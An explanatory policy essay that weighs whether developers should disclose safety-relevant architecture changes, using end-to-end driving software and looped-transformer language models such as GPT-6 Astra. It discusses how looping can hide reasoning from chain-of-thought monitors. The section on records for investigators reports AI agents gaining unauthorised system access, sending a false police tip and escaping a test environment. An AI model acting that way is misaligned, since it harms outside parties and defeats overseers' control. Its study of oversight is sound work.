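# Should AI developers disclose safety-relevant architecture changes to regulators and users?

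## What an architecture change is and what disclosing it means

The architecture of an AI system is which parts it has, how they connect, and what information passes between them. Developers revise architectures fairly often, usually to make a system more capable or cheaper to run. Some revisions also bear on safety, because the tests and arguments for the old system's safety may not apply to the new one. People outside the company usually have no way of noticing these changes. The same regulatory question therefore arises for cars, aircraft and language models. When a developer makes such a change, should it have to tell a regulator, users or the public, and in how much detail?

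Self-driving cars offer a clear example of an architecture change. For roughly two decades, most developers built driving software as a modular system, made of separate parts, and engineers could inspect and test what each part passed to the next. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the usual chain. Sensors collect raw data, and a localisation layer places the car on a map. A perception module finds other road users and estimates their speed, a prediction module forecasts where they will be over the next several seconds, a planning module picks a path, and a control layer turns the path into steering and braking. A person can read what passes between perception and planning, such as a box around each pedestrian. In end-to-end learning, the developer drops the hand-written planning rules and trains one neural network to turn camera images directly into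 steering and acceleration. Tesla made such a change in 2024. Training adjusts the whole network at once to improve the driving, so its internal signals take whatever form serves that goal and need not include a box around each pedestrian.

A language model can change deeply while its users see the same chat window. Most language models are transformers, which turn text into numbers, pass them once through a stack of layers, and produce the next word or piece of a word. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that researchers call the amount of step-by-step computation that fits into one pass the model's "depth". Hard problems need more computation than one pass allows, so the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back in, producing a running text called its chain of thought.

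A developer can also send the numbers through the same layers several times before the model produces a word. This technique is called recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is called a looped transformer. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice. It does 44 layers of computation per word but stores weights (the numbers set by training) for only 22. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) reported that OpenAI had built part of GPT-6 Astra this way.

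Both changes affect what an overseer can read. The car may lose a readable hand-off, while the language model keeps its chain of thought but can do more computation between one written word and the next.

### Architecture, training, data and repairs

An architecture change alters a system's parts, their connections, or the flow of information between them. Developers often change systems in other ways. A new training method changes how they set the weights and can leave the architecture unchanged. Driving networks, for example, commonly learn first by imitating human drivers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as wider safety margins. The same network can go through both stages. New data means more or different examples, such as recordings from countries that drive on the left. Fine-tuning is a further, usually short, round of training on a narrower set of examples,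 such as roadworks. A bug fix corrects a mistake in ordinary code, such as reading a speed limit in the wrong unit.

In practice, engineering work often falls into more than one of these categories. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) turned ordinary language models of about a billion parameters into looped ones. From TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, they kept the first four, dropped the next six, made a loop of the following eight and kept the last four as the exit, then continued training. For the same training budget, the looped models could score higher on mathematics problems than the originals, with fewer parameters. McLeish and colleagues call the procedure "a simple addition to the training pipeline" and compare it to extending the length of text a model can handle. A company could sincerely log it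 as a training run, but it is also an architecture change, because information now loops through layers that it used to pass through once.

Some looped models complicate matters further because the number of loops is a setting. *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) applies the same idea to models that read images, and the operator can set the number of loops at run time regardless of how the model was trained. Raschka describes another model whose operator might choose 8, 32 or 64 loops. Going from 8 to 64 changes neither the weights nor the design, but it multiplies the computation in the looped part by eight.

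Developers also ship several kinds of change together. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 14 of Tesla's driving software is about thirty times the size of version 12 and takes in sound from microphones, and some reports suggest that it routes each driving situation to one of several specialised sub-networks. Other designs combine modular and end-to-end elements. Nvidia's system for Mercedes-Benz runs an end-to-end network alongside a rule-based one and returns control to the rule-based one when a monitor detects low confidence. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes "modular end-to-end" systems, in which developers keep the modules but train them jointly, with planning as the goal.

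The size of an architecture change is a poor guide to its effect. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a technical note from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, deals with the longest run of computation a model can do without passing through something humans can read. A looped transformer that runs 60 layers twice can have about the same opaque serial depth as an ordinary model of 120 layers, so a change of design may leave this depth unchanged. But a developer can make a chain of thought illegible through training alone, e.g. by heavily penalising length. A rule about architecture would miss that training change and might cover the switch to a looped design unnecessarily. An architecture change is safety-relevant when some of the evidence for safety depended on the old design.

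### What a safety case depends on

In several industries, that evidence takes a standard form called a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical systems have since adopted it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three elements. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence consists of test results, data or other established facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

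Here is an invented case for a modular car, far shorter than any real one. It includes the assumption about the car's design that each line depends on.

| Element | What it states | What has to be true of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car is safe enough around pedestrians on city streets at up to 50 km/h. | Some part of the software keeps the car on those streets and under that speed. |
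| Argument | A car that detects pedestrians in time, and brakes for each one in its path, avoids the collisions a car can avoid. | Detection and braking are separate steps, and braking follows from detection. |
| Evidence | In 100,000 recorded crossings, the perception module marked the pedestrian in time in all but three. | There is a perception module, and the planner acts on its marks. |
| Evidence | Reviewers read the planning rules and confirmed that a marked pedestrian in the car's path always triggers braking. | There are rules to read. |

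If a single end-to-end network now drives this car, the claim may well remain true, and the car may even be safer than before. But the rules that the reviewers read no longer exist, and nothing now links the detection figure to braking. Some end-to-end systems still produce a readable picture of their surroundings, such as the predictions of occupied space around the car that Nebot and Berrio Perez mention. The developer would then have to show that the driving depends on that picture. Otherwise it needs other evidence, such as collision rates over many miles or large numbers of simulated crossings, and a new argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

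The same exercise works for a language model that writes software. The claim might be that the company would notice if the model planned to sabotage the code. The evidence might be tests in which a monitor, reading the chain of thought, caught sabotage that the testers had prompted. The argument linking the evidence to the claim would be that planning sabotage takes long reasoning and that long reasoning has to appear in the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) supports the second part of that argument. It finds that the design of the standard transformer forces step-by-step reasoning past a certain length to pass through the chain of thought. Looping raises that length, but knowing that a model loops is not enough to tell whether the increase matters for sabotage. That depends on the number of loops and the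 difficulty of the task.

Lee and colleagues observe that traditional safety cases rely on "stable architectures". In aviation or nuclear power, an accepted safety case largely stands until the next design change or certification. AI systems are less stable, and architecture changes are only one reason. Retraining, fine-tuning, new data, access to new tools and updates to another company's model that the system uses can also make fixed evidence out of date.

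Feakins and colleagues argue that developers should maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system's retirement, and they criticise work on language models for concentrating on release. They say managers might weigh the harms of a novel architecture before anyone builds it, for example a design that performs better but obscures its chain of thought. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that the case should record how the system can change during the period its safety claim covers. A developer that keeps such a record has partly decided which changes require it to reassess safety, but not whether to tell anyone else about them.

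### The choices inside "disclose"

Two people who favour disclosure can want very different policies, because the word leaves open what the developer discloses, to whom, when, and what happens as a result.

At minimum, a developer can say that a change occurred, for example "this version uses a new planning system". It can also report how the change affects safety. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, cites a 2025 paper in which OpenAI's chief scientist and others asked developers to report when their models reason less in visible text. Such a report need not explain what in the design caused the drop. Finally, the developer can disclose the design itself. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives the example of OpenAI, which in 2020 published detailed information on the architecture, training and data of GPT-3.

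Companies have since become more guarded and now often keep their designs as trade secrets. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects for as long as its owner keeps it secret. The owner can sue people who steal or leak it, but not a rival who works it out independently. Publication ends the protection, so it matters who receives a disclosure and on what terms.

The recipient of a disclosure might be a regulator, an outside evaluator (an institute or firm that tests the system), a business customer, an individual user or the public. Each uses the information differently. A hospital that builds a service on another company's language model may have to keep its own safety case up to date, and Lee and colleagues note that suppliers can change such models without notice. The driver of a car that needs supervision mainly needs to know where the new version is likely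 to fail. Confidential disclosure means giving information to a regulator or evaluator who must not publish it, so the developer can in principle share a good deal without revealing it to competitors.

A developer can report an architecture change before release, at release or afterwards. Reporting before release leaves time for objections, but the report may describe a system that is still changing. A later report can draw on experience with the system in use, but by then people have already been exposed to any risks.

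The remaining choice is between notice, where the developer informs the recipient and proceeds, and permission, where it has to wait for an answer. Product regulation has long included versions of both.

Type approval is a regulator's approval of a product design before sale. The manufacturer submits the design for checks and tests, and once the regulator approves it, the manufacturer may sell every unit that matches. If the manufacturer later changes the design, it may need an extension of the approval or a new one. The European Union regulates cars this way.

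Under self-certification, which the United States uses for cars, the manufacturer declares that its product complies with the rules and puts it on sale. The regulator acts afterwards, through testing, investigations and recalls. Because the regulator doesn't approve products before sale, there is no approval to revisit when a design changes, so a duty to report architecture changes would have to come from a separate rule.

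Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to publish evidence of how well overseers can tell what a model is doing and why from its outputs and written reasoning. Companies would also publish enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge how much reasoning could go unwritten. Independent evaluators would check the reports about every six months, and the reports would cover powerful models that the company uses only internally. Nobody would have a veto, whereas a type-approval authority can refuse approval. Such an authority can also receive far more of the design, in confidence and before the first sale.

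## The case for a duty to disclose

Advocates of a duty to disclose architecture changes disagree about what it should require. Some would only require developers to notify a regulator, others would require the regulator's permission, and a few would require public disclosure.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose notification, in which developers would describe new architectures to governments but not to competitors. Permission is the norm where type approval applies. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has proposed a mild form of it for self-driving vehicles. Its plan for a voluntary programme called AV STEP includes reports on updates and a process for amending the terms on which a company takes part (NHTSA, 2024). Independent assessments of a company's safety processes,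 including its safety case, would inform those terms (NHTSA, 2025). The boldest proposal for publication is *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong that calls for making almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs public immediately. Redwood Research wants developers to publish far less.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, fits none of these groups neatly. In his testimony to Congress, *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he asked that manufacturers certify their own conformance to the industry's safety standards and report crashes and other incidents, with much tighter limits on what they could redact. He was asking for openness about results and engineering practice, and only indirectly about design.

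### Reliance on the old safety case

A regulator lets a car onto the road, and a customer gives a language model access to its servers, partly because someone has shown that the system is safe enough for that use. That safety argument covers one system in what *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) calls "a specific application in a specific operating environment". If the developer then rebuilds the system, the regulator and the customer go on relying on an argument that may no longer hold. The developer knows about the change and they don't, so it has a duty to tell them.

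In a 2016 mailing-list discussion titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, just after Tesla released version 7.1 of its software, a safety engineer wrote that with each upgrade the owner has "a new vehicle that has not been driven an inch". The engineer was criticizing the "proven in use" argument, which infers a system's safety from long service without serious failure. On this view, miles driven on the old software are no evidence that the new software is safe. *After the Update Lands*, a newsletter post on car software, calls the result "stale assurance", meaning that the safety case stays valid on paper while the vehicle keeps changing.

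Reliance supports a duty to disclose only safety-relevant changes. Taken literally, the engineer's claim would mean that even a bug fix invalidated millions of miles of evidence, so developers would have to disclose every change. Koopman gave a more careful version in an opinion article for The Hill, writing that makers of self-driving cars could innovate as fast as they liked, provided they justified each departure from conventional vehicle standards in a safety case.

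American law already imposes a related but narrower duty. As Stanford CIS (2024) explains, a manufacturer that finds an unreasonable risk to safety in its vehicles must notify NHTSA and carry out a recall, even if the remedy is an over-the-air software update. An update that fixes no safety problem is not a recall. A company that replaces its planning rules with an end-to-end network to give a smoother ride has found no danger, so this duty doesn't apply, even though much of the company's earlier evidence for safety may no longer hold. In slides from 2025, Koopman objects to treating the recall threshold as a definition of safety, comparing it to calling food edible because it isn't poisonous.

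Who should be notified depends on who relied on the safety case. A regulator that approved the old design based on it has a good claim to decide again, so reliance supports requiring the developer to get the regulator's permission as well as notify it. A business customer that relied on the safety case has a claim to notice. Reliance is a weak reason to publish the change, since most of the public never saw a safety case and at most relied on the regulator to read one.

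### What outsiders can find out for themselves

A duty to disclose is necessary only if outsiders can't detect these changes on their own, and the release of GPT-6 Astra suggests that they can't. The public learned of its recurrent depth from a news report, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, shortly before the model came out. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible, and would share more about the architecture later. Raschka, who specialises in explaining how language models work, was still writing about "architecture rumors" after using Astra for several days following its release. He could tell that it was unusually good at 3D graphics, but could infer little from that about how many times the model looped.

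OpenAI's system card for Astra, the document describing its tests, did acknowledge that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, according to the introduction to Wallstreetcn's Chinese edition of Raschka's essay. But there is no public evidence that the loops are the cause. Raschka's explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs to write out less of its reasoning. OpenAI could try to find out which explanation is right by training similar models with and without loops and comparing them, but an outsider with access only to the finished product cannot.

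Outsiders also have trouble interpreting failures. According to a blog on self-driving safety to which Koopman and Wagner contribute, one bad incident need not invalidate a safety case. The case may have allowed for one such event in 100 million, and only the history of the whole fleet shows whether the incident was that rare event or part of a trend. The manufacturer usually has the most complete history. Unless they are told about a design, outsiders tend to learn about it after something has gone wrong, as pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did with part of its flight-control software in 2018.

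This argument shows that the information has to come from the developer, but not that anyone would use it well. Even the developer may not know what matters. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that safety considerations are not always apparent until a system operates in the real world. In such cases, notice of a change can help a regulator decide what to examine, even though the effects on safety aren't yet known.

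People who don't know what has changed don't know what to ask, which gives some support to publishing architecture changes. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who worked on a risk report for the evaluation group METR, describes the difficulty. Evaluators currently have to justify in advance why each item they want to make public is closely relevant to the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The team therefore had to settle the structure of its argument before it could design its questions. Such a procedure could miss an unexpected architecture change.

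### Warning for governments

Kolt and colleagues, from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, designed their reporting scheme around what governments need to know. It has three goals: to widen awareness of risks, improve developers' safety practices, and give policymakers enough visibility to respond. They argued that regulators are often caught off guard. For example, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not deal with foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots.

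Under their scheme, only governments would receive details of development and deployment, including the architecture, computing power, data and training objectives of current and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, such as test results, accidents and near misses. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive any.

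The word "upcoming" matters most for architecture changes, because a government could learn about a new design before the model existed. Kolt and colleagues suggest that officials might then consult specialists, ask the developer about its design decisions, request more tests or recommend new standards. The reports alone would not give officials a veto.

Kolt and colleagues left several questions open, including whether a date or a level of capability should trigger a report. They also conceded that their categories overlap, as they do for recurrent depth. The loop is an architectural detail that only governments would see, but any loss of monitorability is a risk that other developers and experts should hear about, and it would be hard to explain that loss fully without hinting at the loop. Kolt and colleagues also worried that compulsory reporting of safety tests might lead some developers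 to test less. For a compulsory scheme, they suggested legal protection for companies that report, penalties for misreporting, and money for agencies to hire people who could understand the reports.

Since then, the United States has moved away from the part of the scheme that concerns design. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues could cite an executive order from President Biden requiring reports on the training of very large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some states have passed their own laws, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) describes these as requiring reports of safety incidents, which arrive after the event.

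Pressure for earlier warning grew in 2026. IFP recounts that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research. After a series of incidents involving AI agents, LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more visibility into the models that companies use internally. New bodies could also receive disclosures. Germany decided in June to set up an AI Security Institute, and Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* mentions a proposed US regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. The White House is reportedly reviewing the proposal.

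The need for warning is a good argument for notifying governments early and in confidence, but a poor one for publication, because governments can prepare without the report being made public. The argument also applies to fewer changes than its supporters might like. Few governments would prepare differently on learning that a model has a few more layers, but they have reason to care if developers lose the ability to read its reasoning. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo expect that ability to become more important for public safety and national security.

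### Competition between developers

Koopman told Congress that self-driving companies face tremendous pressure to deploy quickly. With almost no rules on the safety of driving software, they have "a huge incentive to cut corners on safety" and hope to be lucky until the next round of funding. Secrecy can make this worse. Suppose a new design makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor. Customers see the lower price but probably don't see that the model is harder to monitor, so a rival that keeps the easier-to-monitor design loses business and gets no credit for its caution.

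Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn feared OpenAI's example more than Astra itself. They thought it would make looping normal, and that other companies would copy it and go further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. According to Wallstreetcn, Pachocki wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards unmonitorable models, and he said that the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If competitors believe that OpenAI has gone much further than that, they may feel pushed to follow. A figure for computational depth that an outsider had checked could reassure them.

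But disclosure can also help competitors. Once they know a leading company has made looping work, they have a reason to try it, and a detailed published design would save them time. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, another LessWrong post, treats this as an advantage. It proposes opening companies' internal models to their competitors, so that no company could stay far ahead by using secret models to build better ones. Safety teams elsewhere could also test those models and find faults the developer had missed. Sharing models this way might slow the race, but nobody has tried it, and giving rivals access to a model is a much larger step than telling them its architecture has changed.

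Disclosure weakens the developer's incentive to make the trade-off only if the information reaches someone who can respond. Customers can respond if the developer publishes the information, and a regulator can respond if it has the power to withhold permission. Confidential notice to an agency without that power leaves the incentive almost unchanged. Koopman himself proposed minimum safety requirements that would bind every manufacturer, American or foreign. Disclosure would help enforce such requirements but couldn't replace them.

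### Records for courts and investigators

In *Suspicious Minds* (November 2026), the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter argued that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that greater capability must not make AI less open to scrutiny. They started from that year's incidents. OpenAI's agents had spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents had run commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini had escaped from an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies. Both had earlier co-written *Law-Following AI* (2025), which argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law. That standard is hard to enforce if no one can establish what an agent did and why.

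The Hugging Face inquiry shows how much investigators depend on records. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece the attack together. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) puts the records at 1.2 million cache entries and roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. Even with this written reasoning, major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

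A history of architecture changes would also help investigators establish which design was running at the time of an incident, when the developer introduced it, and what the developer then knew about its effects. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* notes that companies' retention policies determine, years in advance, which questions investigators can answer from a record. LaRoche finds that the state laws on incident reports do not specify what evidence developers must keep.

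A history of such disclosures could matter in court. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will claim they could not have foreseen a harm because its cause was novel or obscure, and argues that accepting this defense misplaces responsibility. A developer that had told a regulator its new design was harder to monitor would struggle to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the monitor missing something.

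O'Keefe and Winter's conclusion, however, is about what developers may build, so it supports requiring permission, with readable reasoning as a condition, more than requiring notice. An honest notice that a model's reasoning has become unreadable doesn't give a court the missing evidence. The need for a history of changes supports a weaker duty than any of the three versions, since the developer could keep a dated log and hand it over when an investigator or a court asks. Filing each entry with a regulator at the time would mainly guard against a developer that loses the log or rewrites it after an accident.

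## The case against a duty to disclose

Most opponents of a duty to disclose architecture changes think regulators should monitor how a system performs and leave its design to the engineers. In a March 2025 letter, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents nearly all major carmakers, asked the US transportation secretary for a national "performance-based framework" for self-driving cars (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Consumer Technology Association and other trade groups also signed the letter.

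### Judging results instead of designs

A performance-based rule sets an outcome and lets the company choose the method. An emissions limit, for example, caps what comes out of the exhaust pipe, and the manufacturer decides how to meet it. For self-driving cars, the equivalent might be a maximum crash rate or a minimum score in a set of traffic scenarios. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), commenting on a draft United Nations regulation for automated driving, argues that such rules have served the American public well for decades because they leave room to innovate. According to the Scottish Law Commission, people consulted in Britain about automated vehicles also wanted clear guidance that focused on outcomes and did not prescribe methods in detail.

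In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) make the legal argument that rules tied to technical features go out of date as methods change and tend to catch harmless systems while missing harmful ones. Companies can also design around such rules. For example, the European Union's law on genetically modified crops covers plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops have similar commercial advantages and may be at least as risky.

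Something similar could happen with language models. If a law singled out looped transformers, a developer could stack more layers instead and report nothing. A duty triggered by change would also favour old designs, since a company that kept a worse system would have nothing to file.

But performance rules also have problems. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese calls their supposed superiority "largely theoretical". Companies can evade them, as Volkswagen did with American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash recall a similar scandal in 1998 involving the leading makers of heavy-duty diesel engines. Performance rules can also fail when companies comply honestly, if the test is badly designed. The first American air bag standard used crash-test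 dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that met it put children and smaller adults at additional risk.

Good test results are even harder to interpret when the system is a language model. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Mills (2026) observes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. A regulator that looked only at test scores might see the improvement and miss the loss of oversight.

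The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, quotes NHTSA as saying that the data, methods and metrics for self-driving performance standards "do not yet exist". The alliance takes this as a reason not to rush into standards or reviews before sale, but it is equally a reason not to rely on results alone. The alliance has also asked for carmakers to report fewer results. In its comments on NHTSA's proposed AV STEP programme, it objected to reporting crashes that happen while automated driving is switched off, and wanted to report traffic violations only if they led to a ticket (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2025). In practice, NHTSA asks about technology as well as results. Before Tesla's planned robotaxi launch in Austin in 2025, it asked the company about its technologies, including how the system would react to poor visibility.

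Wang and colleagues accept design-specific rules as a last resort, on three conditions: rules about use and consequences are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Hidden reasoning in a powerful model plausibly meets the first condition, because a regulator that waits for sabotage to show up in the results would act too late. Redwood Research points out that a developer can work out one measure of design, the model's opaque serial depth, before training begins, using the architecture, the training recipe and the planned settings. The second condition is harder to meet, since people disagree about how much of the risk comes from the design.

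### Copying

A design idea that was expensive to discover can be cheap to copy. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a foreign adversary stealing a developer's poorly guarded but powerful algorithmic secret and using it to build powerful models of its own. They add that even a law describing which algorithms are dangerous might give away valuable secrets. Kahn reports that obscuring part of a model's reasoning can also make it harder for others to distil the model, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models on a large scale. A developer might therefore adopt a less readable design, such as looping, partly for security.

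Carmakers mostly worry about competitors. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep a filing confidential because it described possible changes to its driver-assistance system, and claimed that releasing it would cause "substantial competitive harm". The alliance warns that a safety case reveals design choices and the reasons for them, and that each additional reviewer increases the risk of a leak. It also fears that assessors will judge one company's system by what they learned from a rival's.

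These are stronger arguments against publication than against confidential notice, provided that trade-secret law and the agency's security keep the information confidential. The idea behind looping was also public well before Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* traces academic work on it back to 2023. Competitors lacked evidence that a leading company thought looping worthwhile in a frontier model, and they got that from The Information without any filing. By 3 September, the day OpenAI published Astra's system card, 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) had explained the technique to Chinese readers and noted that OpenAI hadn't invented it.

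A developer can also disclose something useful without describing the design. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 gave outsiders a rough limit on Astra's hidden computation without revealing which layers loop. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low and could easily raise it. He asked whether a little fine-tuning would let the model make good use of many more loops, and whether the design made much greater depth a natural next step. Answering him would reveal more than Pachocki did. Redwood Research concedes that its own reporting proposal would involve sharing some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies it.

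### Whether agencies can judge what they receive

Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that regulators "will almost surely never have sufficient capacity" among their staff to dictate how companies design and train algorithms. The alliance claims that no jurisdiction can currently assess safety cases in the depth that the draft UN regulation envisages. In its 2025 comments, it also warned that NHTSA "could easily be overwhelmed" by reports of every time a car under development put itself into a safe state, for instance by stopping. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that government has little technical expertise in language models, and that a rule covering too many systems will draw that expertise away from the most dangerous ones.

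However, asking good questions about a design takes less expertise than dictating one. An official who learns that a carmaker has dropped its planning rules can ask what evidence now supports the safety case, without knowing how to build the replacement. Performance rules also need capable staff to choose the tests and check for cheating. The carmakers' position is not entirely consistent. In its 2025 comments, the alliance doubted that independent assessors could evaluate a safety case, but also argued that they would do most of the technical review, so NHTSA's share should be "relatively uncomplicated". It wanted an answer within 180 days, with silence counting as approval.

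Even so, regulators' shortage of staff is a serious objection. If nobody at the agency understands a filing, disclosure may not make the public safer, and after an accident the company can say that the regulator knew about the design and raised no concern. The agency needs people who can tell which filings deserve a follow-up.

### What a duty would encourage developers to do

A carmaker may pass up a safer software design if adopting it means rewriting hundreds of pages for a regulator. The alliance says that extensive documentation can "freeze specifications" and slow the repeated revisions through which driving systems improve. It asks regulators not to require full recertification when a manufacturer makes small adjustments to the conditions in which a car may drive itself. It also expects the costs to fall hardest on small manufacturers and new entrants.

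Developers might also split a redesign into changes too small to report. Ball and Ramakrishnan predict that companies will try to keep their models just below any threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. Companies could do something similar with architecture by making ten small changes that add up to a new system, none of them reportable. A regulator could respond by comparing each version with the last one reported instead of the last one released, but the company would still have some room to argue about which changes count.

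Ball and Ramakrishnan, like Kolt and colleagues, also worry about rules that discourage testing, such as a law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous property in its model. This is a good objection to a duty that begins when a company finds that its model has become harder to monitor, but a poor one to a duty that begins when the company changes the architecture, because engineers don't need tests to know that they have added a loop.

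How much a duty to disclose would slow safer designs depends on what it requires. The alliance objected to a large system of safety cases, audits and approvals. A two-page notice sent on the day of release would cost far less. Nobody has good figures for the cost of even the large system, and the alliance points out that the draft UN regulation acknowledges a lack of quantitative data on costs.

### Training, scale and the rest of the system

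Architecture may also be the wrong thing to watch. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) lists hardware, software, data and training as possible sources of an AI system's problems, alone or in combination. OpenAI's o1 shows how much training can matter. OpenAI released it in September 2024, having trained it through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A rule that covered only architecture changes could have missed this advance too.

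Astra is a more awkward example for supporters of a duty to disclose, because OpenAI attributes the model's reduced monitorability to greater capability, not to recurrent depth. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at the company, making this claim. *Astra is hard to monitor* replies that this would be "extremely bad news" if true, because every more capable model would be harder to monitor.

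If training and scale matter as much as architecture, developers should arguably report changes to them too. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover companies instead of models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That avoids a technical threshold for who is covered, but it doesn't settle what a covered company should report, and they accept that some requirements might still concern the properties of models.

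Architecture also deserves some attention of its own. The number of loops can be a setting, so two models with the same depth today may differ in how easily their developers can increase that depth. A regulator that had seen only today's test results wouldn't know about this difference.

### Publishing frameworks and test results

A middle option is for some developers to publish how they manage risk and what their tests found, but not their full designs. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a law along these lines for only the largest developers, with possible thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research and capital spending. Each would publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. Each would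 also declare that it was following its framework, and lying about this would be illegal.

The developer would publish a system card with each model it releases, summarising the tests, their results and any safeguards needed as a result. It could redact details that would endanger the public or the model's security, and would have to update the card if the model were "substantially revised". Anthropic wants these requirements to stay flexible because testing methods go out of date within months, which is also a problem for any regulation based on fixed tests.

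Astra's system card gives an idea of what such publication can achieve. OpenAI devoted close to 30 pages to monitorability, including an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, and about one to the model's data and training. Readers could learn about the loss of monitorability without seeing the design, but they couldn't tell whether the next version would be worse. OpenAI also wrote that it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo noted that it didn't say how it might define that limit.

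Even the carmakers would accept part of this approach. Their alliance supports a structured safety case and suggests that NHTSA could check compliance by reviewing documents and auditing companies instead of approving cars before sale. Publishing test results is probably enough if the tests would detect whatever the new design has made worse. But if a redesign has made the old tests uninformative, a reader who doesn't know about it may take a good score at face value. Anthropic's update rule would help only if such a redesign counted as a "substantial revision", a term Anthropic doesn't define in its proposal.

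### The factual disagreements

Supporters and opponents of a duty differ partly about values, such as how much commercial secrecy is worth. But they also disagree about questions that evidence could help answer:

- How often does an architecture change undermine an earlier safety case, compared with a change in training, data or scale? Experiments that vary one of these at a time would be the best evidence.
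- Do crashes, incidents and test scores reveal the dangers of a new design before it does serious harm? Systems that passed their tests and later failed because of how they were built would count against relying on results.
- When developers have told regulators about design changes, did the regulators understand them, and did they ask for more tests or block anything? Vehicle and aircraft regulators have the longest records.
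- Can a law define reportable changes so that two competent engineers would usually agree on what to report?
- Do filing duties delay safer designs, or lead companies to split redesigns into small steps? Release histories from before and after a duty took effect could show this.
- How much does a filing tell competitors that they couldn't learn from research papers, former employees or the press, and how often do confidential filings leak?
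- Can an outside evaluator verify a summary, such as a figure for computational depth, without seeing the design, and does that figure predict anything about safety?
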